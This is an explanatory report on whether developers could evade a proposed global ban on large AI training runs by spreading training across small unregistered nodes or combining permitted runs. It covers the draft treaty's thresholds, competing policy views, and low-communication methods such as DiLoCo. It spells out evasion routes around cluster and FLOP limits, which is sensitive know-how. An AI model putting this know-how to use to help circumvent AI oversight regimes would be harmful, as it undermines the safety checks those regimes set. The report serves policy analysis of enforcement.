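# Decentralized and sub-threshold training as a way around a global ban on large AI training runs

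## What a ban on large training runs would prohibit, and the two ways around it

A ban on large AI training runs is a proposed international measure under which states would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Its supporters want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task, until someone knows how to build it safely. No such ban is in force. The proposal relies on the fact that the most capable models are trained in very large buildings full of specialized chips, which governments can find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines what would happen to the proposal if developers didn't need those buildings. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that favors a halt. Developers might spread one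 run across many small groups of chips in different places, or use many small, permitted runs that add up to a forbidden one. Inspectors who watch only the large sites would miss both.

### Training runs and their size

Present-day AI models consist of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The chips pass a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. They then repeat the process with the next batch. Developers call the long first phase pre-training. Shorter rounds of further training, called post-training, turn the raw model into a usable assistant or a specialized model.

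Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. For the usual kind of language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the cycle just described. For each parameter, passing one token through the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. Rahman lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

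FLOP measures total computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. The kind of ban discussed here limits both total FLOP and FLOP per second.

Large runs normally happen in one place because ordinary training needs very fast links between chips. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the data among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group computes an update, and the groups must synchronize, or combine their updates into one model, before the next step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. Rahman puts the connections inside modern data centers at 400 gigabits per second or more, and uses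 100 megabits per second for consumer internet. At those speeds, moving 140 gigabytes takes about three seconds in a data center and about three hours over consumer internet, and a large run synchronizes many thousands of times.

Using a single site also lets technicians maintain all the hardware in one place, and a run on tightly linked chips recovers more easily when some of them fail. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. A site that large shows up in satellite images and on the power grid.

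### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's example treaty, published in November 2025. The treaty has fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. Rahman calls it the most restrictive proposal in the literature on controlling AI through computing power. The draft agreement, as it is called here, is the model of a ban throughout this report.

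Its central rule bans training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold may go ahead under supervision. The developer must report the run beforehand and open the training code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can pause it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions, even above the Strict Threshold, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

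The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues included these older models because a treaty cannot recall parameters that have already been released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had made the parameters of many of them available for anyone to download. The draft lets people use these models but limits how much further anyone may train them.

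The agreement also restricts hardware by its computing speed, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and states have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and consolidate all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the limit to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab, well beyond what a household owns.

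A cluster limit is worth little without a definition of a cluster, since an owner could otherwise describe one big machine as several little ones. The original definition joins chips together for counting purposes on any of three grounds:

- they are in the same physical location;
- the combined bandwidth between the separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second; or
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

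Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count as a covered cluster on the first ground. Scher and colleagues set the bandwidth figure above the speed of internet connections outside data centers so that ordinary users would not exceed it. Two nodes on home connections therefore fall far below it. (A node is one self-contained group of chips taking part in a run spread over several places.) Only the last ground, which sets no minimum for distance or bandwidth, covers such nodes.

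### Why computation, and why so little

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late if it is already dangerous. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that outsiders can check this estimate by monitoring chips, and that FLOP tracks the cost of a run and, loosely, the ability of the resulting model.

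Training compute is only a loose indicator of a model's capability. Better algorithms and cleaner data produce a stronger model from the same FLOP, and computation spent after pre-training can raise performance in ways that researchers understand less well. MIRI concedes both points and acknowledges unsettled questions about how to count training compute. The draft tries to keep the relation between compute and capability steady by also restricting research into better training methods.

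The thresholds are set cautiously because no one knows how much computation superintelligence would take. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The Strict Threshold is therefore below even the near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Around 30 models had passed 10^25 by then. A run at the Strict Threshold would have cost roughly a million dollars, which is little by the industry's standards.

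The threshold also leaves room for progress before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one to two years after it wrote. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the estimated rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve about as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP did a year earlier, so a model trained at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3. The draft lets the technical body propose new thresholds, and in an emergency its director can change them immediately for thirty days.

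MIRI states part of the case against setting the threshold so low. A low threshold would block useful models that would have done no harm. It is also harder to enforce, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave the difficulty of enforcement little weight, but it deserves more from anyone worried about scattered training, as the arithmetic of the two limits shows.

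### Two years on sixteen chips

The cluster limit exists to make illegal runs too slow to be worth attempting on unregistered hardware. How slow depends on the precision of the numbers and on how busy the chips are. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its top speed is some 1,980 trillion operations per second. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data. At 50% utilization, which is realistic but on the optimistic side, each chip delivers 990 trillion useful operations per second, and sixteen of them deliver about 1.58 × 10^16. Then:

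10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about 7.3 days

The 8-bit format speeds up training but does not let the developer perform more operations under the limit. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full because it uses the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. With 16-bit numbers, the longer run would take four years.

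The largest cluster that escapes registration can reach the Monitored Threshold in a week but needs two years to reach the Strict Threshold. MIRI says a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. The post-training limit is less protected, because sixteen H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, an ordinary length for a training run. An unregistered cluster could therefore break that limit on its own.

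All of these times assume that a cluster works alone. If several clusters of the maximum size could share one run with no loss of efficiency, ten would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, and a hundred in about a week. Real runs lose efficiency when developers spread them out, so the true times are longer, but combining clusters still weakens the cluster limit. The draft's low threshold also makes evasion easier, because a single cluster can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, while reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would take at least a hundred.

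### Thresholds in existing law

Several governments have written FLOP thresholds into law, but none of these laws bans training runs above its threshold. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). California's SB 53, which applies at 10^26 FLOP, requires transparency and incident reporting, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

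| Rule | Line | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring of the run |
| Draft agreement, post-training limit | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run above this size |
| Draft agreement, Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run above this size |
| Draft agreement, cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring of the chips |
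| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and red-teaming |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds like those in Europe and California as an easy way to pick out models that merit a closer look. A threshold used this way can miss some models and still be useful. A developer who stays under the European threshold avoids some testing, but regulators can still examine the model once it is on the market. A ban is meant to prevent the model from ever existing, so a single successful evasion defeats its purpose, and the developer has far more to gain from attempting one.

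In late 2026, governments have issued statements of principle but have not agreed on any limit on computation. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations in September that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it the same week. The United States and China still agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, but none of the four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the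 sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) would cap training.

Two proposals go further. A bill before the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence, as *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September. On November 30, OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on how far their systems may surpass human ability (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI's proposal would limit capability, the kind of limit Scher and colleagues would prefer if anyone could apply it before training.

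### The two ways around

One way around the ban is to spread a single run over many small nodes. Each node stays within the cluster limit and so escapes registration, while the run as a whole exceeds the Strict Threshold. The usual training procedure needs too much bandwidth to do this over ordinary internet connections, as explained above. Low-communication training, a family of methods that let nodes exchange far less data, has made it a serious possibility.

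Such runs come in two forms, which policy debates often confuse. Kryś and colleagues use the term "distributed training" only for a run across physically distant sites under one coordinator. Several leading developers already do this. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They did so because it was hard to get enough electricity at a single site, and data centers of that size would have to be registered under a ban anyway. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the chips. The startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model this way, with contributors on different continents.

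A ban would be considerably harder to enforce against a fully decentralized run than against a distributed one. A government can order the organization behind a distributed run to stop, but a fully decentralized run would have no central point of control and could continue if some participants dropped out. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralized.

The other way around the ban is to combine many runs that are each permitted. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP add up to almost 10^24, and none of them needs approval. If someone could merge the results into one model as good as a single large run would produce, the Strict Threshold would fail. Kryś and colleagues use the term compute structuring for dividing a workload to avoid government oversight. The word comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a deposit to stay below the reporting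 limit.

Scher and colleagues anticipated both workarounds. They chose the cluster limit partly to make training across several small sets of chips difficult. Small stocks of chips may stay outside the declared facilities only if their owners do not network them into a covered cluster or use them for prohibited training. States may not break up existing clusters to escape the definition. The Strict Threshold applies to a training run wherever its chips are, so a run that exceeds it is illegal even if it is spread over a thousand nodes.

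The text is weaker against combined runs. It limits each run separately and has no explicit rule for adding runs together, whereas the EU's Act counts the total computation that goes into a model before its release. If the runs exchange no data during training, a lawyer could argue that the chips were never "networked to perform workloads together". Negotiators could probably close that gap by adding a sentence.

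Better wording would not help inspectors who don't know that the chips exist. Rahman, whose employer published the draft, criticizes it on this point and proposes an additional registration limit based on the chips' memory. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Rahman also points out that even if inspectors find a node, they may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

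## The main views on whether such a ban can hold

Writers on decentralized training draw four different conclusions. Some hold that a limit on large runs must either fail or expand into control of computing in general. Others expect decentralized runs to stay too small or too visible to matter for some years. Rahman, at MIRI, argues that a few more rules on AI chips would close this way around a ban. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, argues that such rules will last only if states also restrain research into better training methods.

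Only the MIRI researchers wrote with the draft agreement in mind. The others mostly discussed milder rules, such as duties to report or test models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or AI regulation in general. Some of their arguments become weaker when applied to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and others become stronger.

### A ban fails, or it must govern computing itself

*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) makes the broadest argument. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies that AI is a distinct technology. He describes AI as a collection of applications that run on computing devices, networks, digitized data and software, all of which serve every other use of computers too. Governing AI would therefore mean governing chip production, cloud companies, the internet, data and software, which together make up nearly all of computing. No state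 has authority over that whole system, and controls that broad would also greatly restrict free expression, competition and invention. Mueller concludes that proposals to govern AI are often unworkable, or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, or both.

Mueller wrote more than a year before MIRI published its draft, and his argument doesn't depend on scattered training. It implies that a ban would keep expanding, because whenever developers found a way to train outside the monitored buildings, the authorities would have to regulate another part of the system. But to limit training runs, authorities need a way to recognize training and count operations, not a definition of AI. The draft applies its limit to specialized chips in quantities that few people own. Mueller's conclusion therefore holds for a ban only if small or ordinary machines can do the forbidden training, which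 is a factual question.

Mueller also rejects the reason for having a ban. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fear of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) to three connected fallacies. Someone who agrees with him would see no need for a ban, even if it could be enforced.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a narrower case in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. He objected to any law that attaches duties to a FLOP figure. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small firms until legislators have to raise it. Meanwhile, developers learn to get more from less computing, and the abilities that worried the legislators appear in models below the threshold. Ball cited GPT-4, which OpenAI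 released in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. He added that OpenAI's o1 models, which improve their answers by reasoning for longer, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models.

Ball thought scattered training makes matters worse because evaders can see from a threshold exactly what size to stay under. He was referring to proposals to make data centers verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power for a very large run. He expected the techniques for splitting runs to improve, since almost everyone in the field gains from them. Large companies can't get enough electricity at one site, universities and startups would like to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have to work around US export controls.

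Ball was less sure of the technology than his title suggests. He didn't know whether developers could split a run between data centers with different owners, or between different kinds of chips, and he thought a run on millions of home computers unlikely. He also used "decentralized" for any run across several data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. He advised policymakers to assume that they do not control AI, and to build institutions that can cope with it. He warned that trying to control it could fail as the war on drugs did and drive development underground.

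The agreement's drafters can answer part of this, since the coalition can lower the threshold as methods improve. They have a weaker answer to Ball's warning about prohibition. That warning applies more strongly to a ban than to the laws he was criticizing, because a developer gains more by evading a ban than by evading a reporting rule.

### The political case for open networks

The builders of decentralized networks are trying to bring about what Ball forecasts. Alexander Long founded Pluralis, a company that trains models on machines with many different owners. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) described the company's goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate the field.

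Long (2025) argues in *A Third Path* that this matters because only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model. Openly released models don't change that, because the public depends on the same companies to release them. If AI makes much of today's office and professional work redundant, the companies that control the models will have extreme power over everyone else. Long doesn't expect falling prices to prevent this. He points to Standard Oil, which had a complete monopoly by the end of its first thirty years, even though kerosene had fallen from 26 cents a gallon to 5 cents over that time.

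Long's remedy is to let many people jointly train and own a model. He concedes that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for the most advanced models, so the network has to reward contributors with a share in the model. That share is worth something only if nobody can take a copy of the whole model, so in Long's scheme, which he calls Protocol Learning, each participant holds a fragment and the whole never exists in one place.

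In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) argues that decentralized training would make advanced AI safer because open training is more transparent than what companies do today, many parties would share in governing the model, and broad access would reduce the risk further. He also names the main difficulty, the "No-Off Problem", which is that no single party can halt a model that a crowd has trained. *Position Paper* (Long, 2024), an alternative summary of the same work, grants that decentralization "circumvents centralized governance efforts", which supporters of a ban would cite as their main objection to the project.

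Jake Brukhman has taken the argument to a wider public. He has a financial interest in the outcome because he founded CoinFund, an investment firm that co-led Pluralis's $7.6 million seed round. Brukhman (2025), in *For the U.S. to maintain tech supremacy, it must embrace decentralization*, said that the entrepreneurs best placed to counter Big Tech's dominance are those developing decentralized alternatives. By June 2026 he was also warning that, without open AI on decentralized networks, the technology could fall under censorship and unilateral state control, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoinFund Founder Warns of AI Centralization, Backs Decentralized Models*. A month later, Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, described decentralized networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China, closing the gap faster than either.

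Other builders share the worry about concentration. Gensyn's *GPT@home* asks whether people are comfortable with one or two companies controlling every leading system, and adds that smaller laboratories can't afford to test their ideas at scale. Pluralis now introduces itself with a line from Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) questioning who has the power to train these models and who merely lives with the results.

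Some people outside the business also take the argument seriously. Kryś and colleagues regard decentralized training as a challenge for regulators, but they list reducing harmful concentrations of power among its possible benefits. Clark (2025) observed in the newsletter *Import AI* that much AI policy assumes a very small number of developers. He wrote that loose federations of organizations could start to compete if models trained across many sites turn out to be good.

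Long and Brukhman make a stronger case against the present market than against a ban. Long objects to a few companies owning the most powerful models, but under a ban that worked, nobody would own any model above the limit. Brukhman's worry about state control would remain, because the coalition's governments would decide who may use large numbers of chips. The networks Long and Brukhman describe publicly advertise for contributors and reward them, so a government could easily learn that they exist, though it might have great trouble stopping one whose members live in many countries.

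### Too small or too visible to matter soon

Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, agrees with Long about the technology but disagrees about the chips. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), he judges that engineers could probably train a model as large as today's leading ones over the internet. The companies that can afford the biggest data centers have no reason to train this way, because their own sites are more efficient. That leaves the method to smaller groups, which Sevilla forecasts are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

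The forecast is little reassurance to supporters of the draft agreement because Sevilla compares the networks with the leading companies, whose runs keep growing. The Strict Threshold is already well below those runs, so a network could stay far behind the leaders and still exceed it. Sevilla expects decentralized models not to trail very far behind. He also points out that enforcement that relies on training taking place in large data centers won't reach models small enough for these networks to train.

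In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say that fears about decentralized training are overstated. A company may spread its chips over many buildings, but only about a dozen companies own enough of them to train a leading model, so governments have few companies to watch. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share that information. An outsider who tried to build enough sites in secret would face enormous costs and a shortage of chips, and the construction needed to connect the sites with fiber-optic cables would be hard to miss.

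That last obstacle exists only if the sites need special cables. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for training a leading model on ordinary computers. Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI in December 2025, was optimistic that bandwidth would not be the limit any time soon. The Transformer article has "yet" in its title because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training does. If developers come to rely on it more, they may no longer need the large sites and cables that make their work easy to see. Erdil cautioned that researchers understood this kind of training less well.

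Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies combine their usage records to detect customers who split one large job among several accounts or companies. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, that these companies check who their customers are and report large jobs, and that a developer wants to finish within about eighteen months. They concede that the scheme would fail if the pieces could train with almost no data passing between them.

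Seferis and Fist had reporting rules in mind, and their reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a ban. Their scheme covers rented chips, but the draft agreement is weakest on chips that someone owns and hasn't declared. They also regard an evader as effectively harmless if detection forces the run to take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved ahead by then. A ban is supposed to prevent that progress, so a developer who spent four years on a forbidden model would still finish ahead of everyone who had obeyed.

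### More rules on AI chips

Rahman accepts that the gap exists and treats it as an enforcement problem. In his April MIRI post, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), he proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s carry that much. Each node in a scattered run needs chips with enough of this memory to hold all or part of the model. Limiting memory as well as speed would shrink the largest node that an owner may leave unregistered. According to Rahman's model, an evader would then need more nodes and more money.

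Every additional node makes the operation harder to keep secret, and Rahman relies more on people and records than on hardware to expose it. States would locate most existing chips when the agreement took effect, leaving few to hide. The United States and China could inspect suspicious sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain many nodes, and the treaty would reward and protect any who reported what they saw. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting to trace the money. Given these measures, he thinks an evader would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

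If Rahman is right, Mueller is wrong about where a ban must lead, because the added rules would apply only to AI chips, not ordinary computers.

In its April post, MIRI presented the memory limit as a simple change that closes the loophole. In a later summary of Rahman's full paper, it said that the cost of evasion would be unappealing but not prohibitive, and that regulators would need chip tracking and whistleblower programs as well as limits on unregistered hardware. The later account is more convincing, because a determined government or company could pay the extra cost of a scattered run under a memory limit. The proposal therefore depends on someone noticing the run.

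Declared facilities also need supervision, and the tools for that are immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. These include counters inside chips that record how much computation they have done, and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. Inspectors and whistleblowers can start work without these tools, so the delay hinders Rahman's plan for finding hidden nodes less than it hinders the monitoring of known sites.

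### Only while training methods stand still

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that a memory limit like Rahman's "might be sufficient" against decentralized training, but he worries more about how long any limit would last. A ban on large runs works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions. States could respond by lowering the limits, but then they would have to track smaller clusters and intrude on more people. If a single consumer chip could one day train a dangerous model, states would have no lower limit left to set. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

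The same reasoning underlies the limits on research in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Aaron Scher, the agreement's first author, returned to the subject in a 2026 paper. According to MIRI's summary, a durable halt might try to freeze algorithms and data as well as computing power. Scher examines more than twenty ways for states that distrust each other to check compliance, but he doesn't recommend particular restrictions.

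Barnett and Rahman are colleagues with compatible positions. Rahman wants to amend an agreement that already limits research. He focuses on evaders who use known methods, while Barnett considers what happens after those methods improve.

Barnett, like Ball, expects a fixed FLOP threshold to become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Ball concludes that governments should stop relying on thresholds, while Barnett concludes that they should slow the research that makes thresholds less effective. Barnett's proposal would not restrict ordinary computers, but it would restrict what scientists may work on, so Mueller's concern about the downsides of control applies to it too.

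### Where the views part

| Position | Who holds it | What they were writing about | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban fails or spreads to computing in general | Mueller; Ball in Hyperdimensional | AI regulation in general; FLOP thresholds | Small or ordinary machines can do the forbidden work |
| Open networks will escape central control, and should | Long; Brukhman | The power of large companies and states | Rewards can attract enough chips |
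| Scattered runs stay too small or too visible for now | Sevilla at Epoch AI; Heim and Pilz in Transformer; Seferis and Fist | Leading models and reporting rules | Few organizations control enough chips |
| More rules on AI chips close the gap | Rahman | The draft agreement | Someone notices a large hidden network |
| The gap closes only while methods stand still | Barnett; Scher and colleagues | The draft agreement | States can restrain research and check that others do |

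Much of the disagreement is about how much efficiency a training run loses when it is spread across many small nodes. If the loss is severe, the cluster limit works almost unaided, and Ball's prediction fails for a ban. If the loss is mild, the ban's success depends on who can gather the chips. Long and Sevilla disagree about who can, though both believe the techniques can work. For the draft agreement, the relevant number of chips is the number needed for a run at the Strict Threshold.

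A ban's success also depends on whether developers can combine the results of permitted runs. Most of these writers assume a single run whose parts keep communicating. Seferis and Fist admit that their scheme would miss parts that hardly communicate, and Rahman's memory limit would do little to stop a developer who could merge the results of many small, legal runs into one powerful model.

The optimists also disagree about how to find a scattered run. Heim and Pilz would watch the few companies with enough hardware, and Seferis and Fist would search cloud records. Neither approach is designed for small groups of undeclared chips in private hands. To find those, Rahman relies on informants, inspectors and financial records.

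Finally, the views differ on how far controls would have to reach. Rahman would limit them to AI chips and the people who handle them. Barnett would also cover research, and if smaller measures failed he would consider asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Mueller expects controls to extend to nearly all computing devices. Better evidence about training could show who is right about what enforcement requires, but people who agreed on that could still disagree about whether a ban was worth the burden.

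## How one model is trained over ordinary internet connections

Developers have already trained large language models over ordinary internet connections. The run that used the most computation, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 48 times the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold and nearly half its Strict Threshold. In such runs, nodes exchange updates less often, send fewer bits each time and, in some cases, keep computing while the data travels. Some projects also split the model so that no node has to hold all of it.

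### Why a slow link defeats ordinary training

The ordinary method described earlier is called data-parallel training. Each node's update is a gradient, a list with one correction for every parameter. The nodes average their gradients and apply the same average to every copy of the model. No node can start the next batch until this exchange is complete.

The amount of data in each exchange depends on the size of the model, so large models suffer most. Epoch AI worked out the case of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens in each batch, training takes about 235,000 steps. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, with 32 bits for each correction, one exchange takes:

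2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days

The factor of two covers sending the node's own gradient and receiving the average. Repeating the exchange 235,000 times would take about 5,000 years. Adding nodes would not shorten this, because each would still have to send and receive a full-sized gradient. By the same arithmetic, a model that synchronizes in ten minutes could have only about 600 million parameters.

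### Many local steps for each exchange

The simplest remedy is to exchange less often. In local SGD, each node trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the nodes average their copies. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch.) Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that this can work as well as ordinary training on convex problems, whose error has a single valley. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, or a thousandfold in a run of a million steps. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so the case for using local SGD there rests on experiments.

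Google DeepMind's version for language models is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, a round has five steps:

1. Every node copies the shared model.
2. Each node trains its copy for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.)
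3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. The nodes average these differences, either directly with one another or through a server.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model.

In symbols, round t is:

Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)

Δ(t) = [Δ₁(t) + Δ₂(t) + … + Δₖ(t)] ÷ k

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

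Here θ(t−1) is the full list of the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, and θᵢ(t) is node i's copy after its H local steps. Δᵢ(t) is the difference that node i sends, k is the number of nodes, and Δ(t) is the average difference. θ(t) is the new shared model. OuterOpt is the outer optimizer, which uses Δ(t) the way an ordinary optimizer uses a gradient, so engineers call Δ(t) the outer gradient or pseudo-gradient.

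Suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00, and two nodes finish with it at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, with an average of 0.08. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts that average and sets the parameter to 0.92, the mean of the two copies. Douillard and colleagues got better models from Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In its usual form:

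m(t) = μ × m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × [Δ(t) + μ × m(t)]

The term m(t) is a running total of past differences, μ (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly old differences fade from that total, and η sets the size of the outer step.

In the main experiment, eight nodes used DiLoCo with H = 500 to train a model of 150 million parameters, starting from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.) Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Spending the same computation on eight times as many ordinary updates, one after another, gave a better perplexity, 14.72, but took eight times as long.

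Longer gaps between exchanges reduce the model's quality somewhat. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%. For a fixed amount of computation, quality also falls as the number of nodes grows, which matters more for a run on hundreds of small clusters than for one on eight.

### Sending less in each exchange

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but each one still contains a number for every parameter, and the nodes sit idle until it finishes. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced both problems. They divided the model into fragments of three layers and synchronized the fragments in turn. In a 24-layer model, this cuts the largest burst of traffic to an eighth, although the total stays the same. The nodes also keep training while a fragment is being exchanged, then blend the result into their own copies when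 it arrives. Delays of up to ten steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%.

The main drawback is the extra memory required. A node has to store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum as well as its own working copy, which takes 66% more memory than ordinary training. Most of the extra data can stay in the computer's main memory until a fragment needs it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra load on accelerator memory would then be about 2%.

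Quantization makes the updates smaller by rounding the numbers so that each takes fewer bits. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version of the method, halved the traffic by using 16 bits instead of 32, with no noticeable loss of quality. Douillard and colleagues used 4 bits and also found no loss of quality. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with streaming, 4-bit numbers and H = 100. The nodes exchanged 1.1 terabytes, compared with 441 for ordinary training, and the final error was practically the same (2.66 against 2.67). These comparisons used only two nodes, so the results are weak evidence about networks of dozens or hundreds.

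A node can save even more through sparsification, which means sending only the largest changes. Discarding the rest is harmful. Douillard and colleagues found that setting values to zero damaged the model significantly more than rounding them did. Error feedback reduces the harm by keeping a record of whatever the node did not send and adding it to the next update. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines this with quantization:

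u = β × e + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(u))

e′ = u − s

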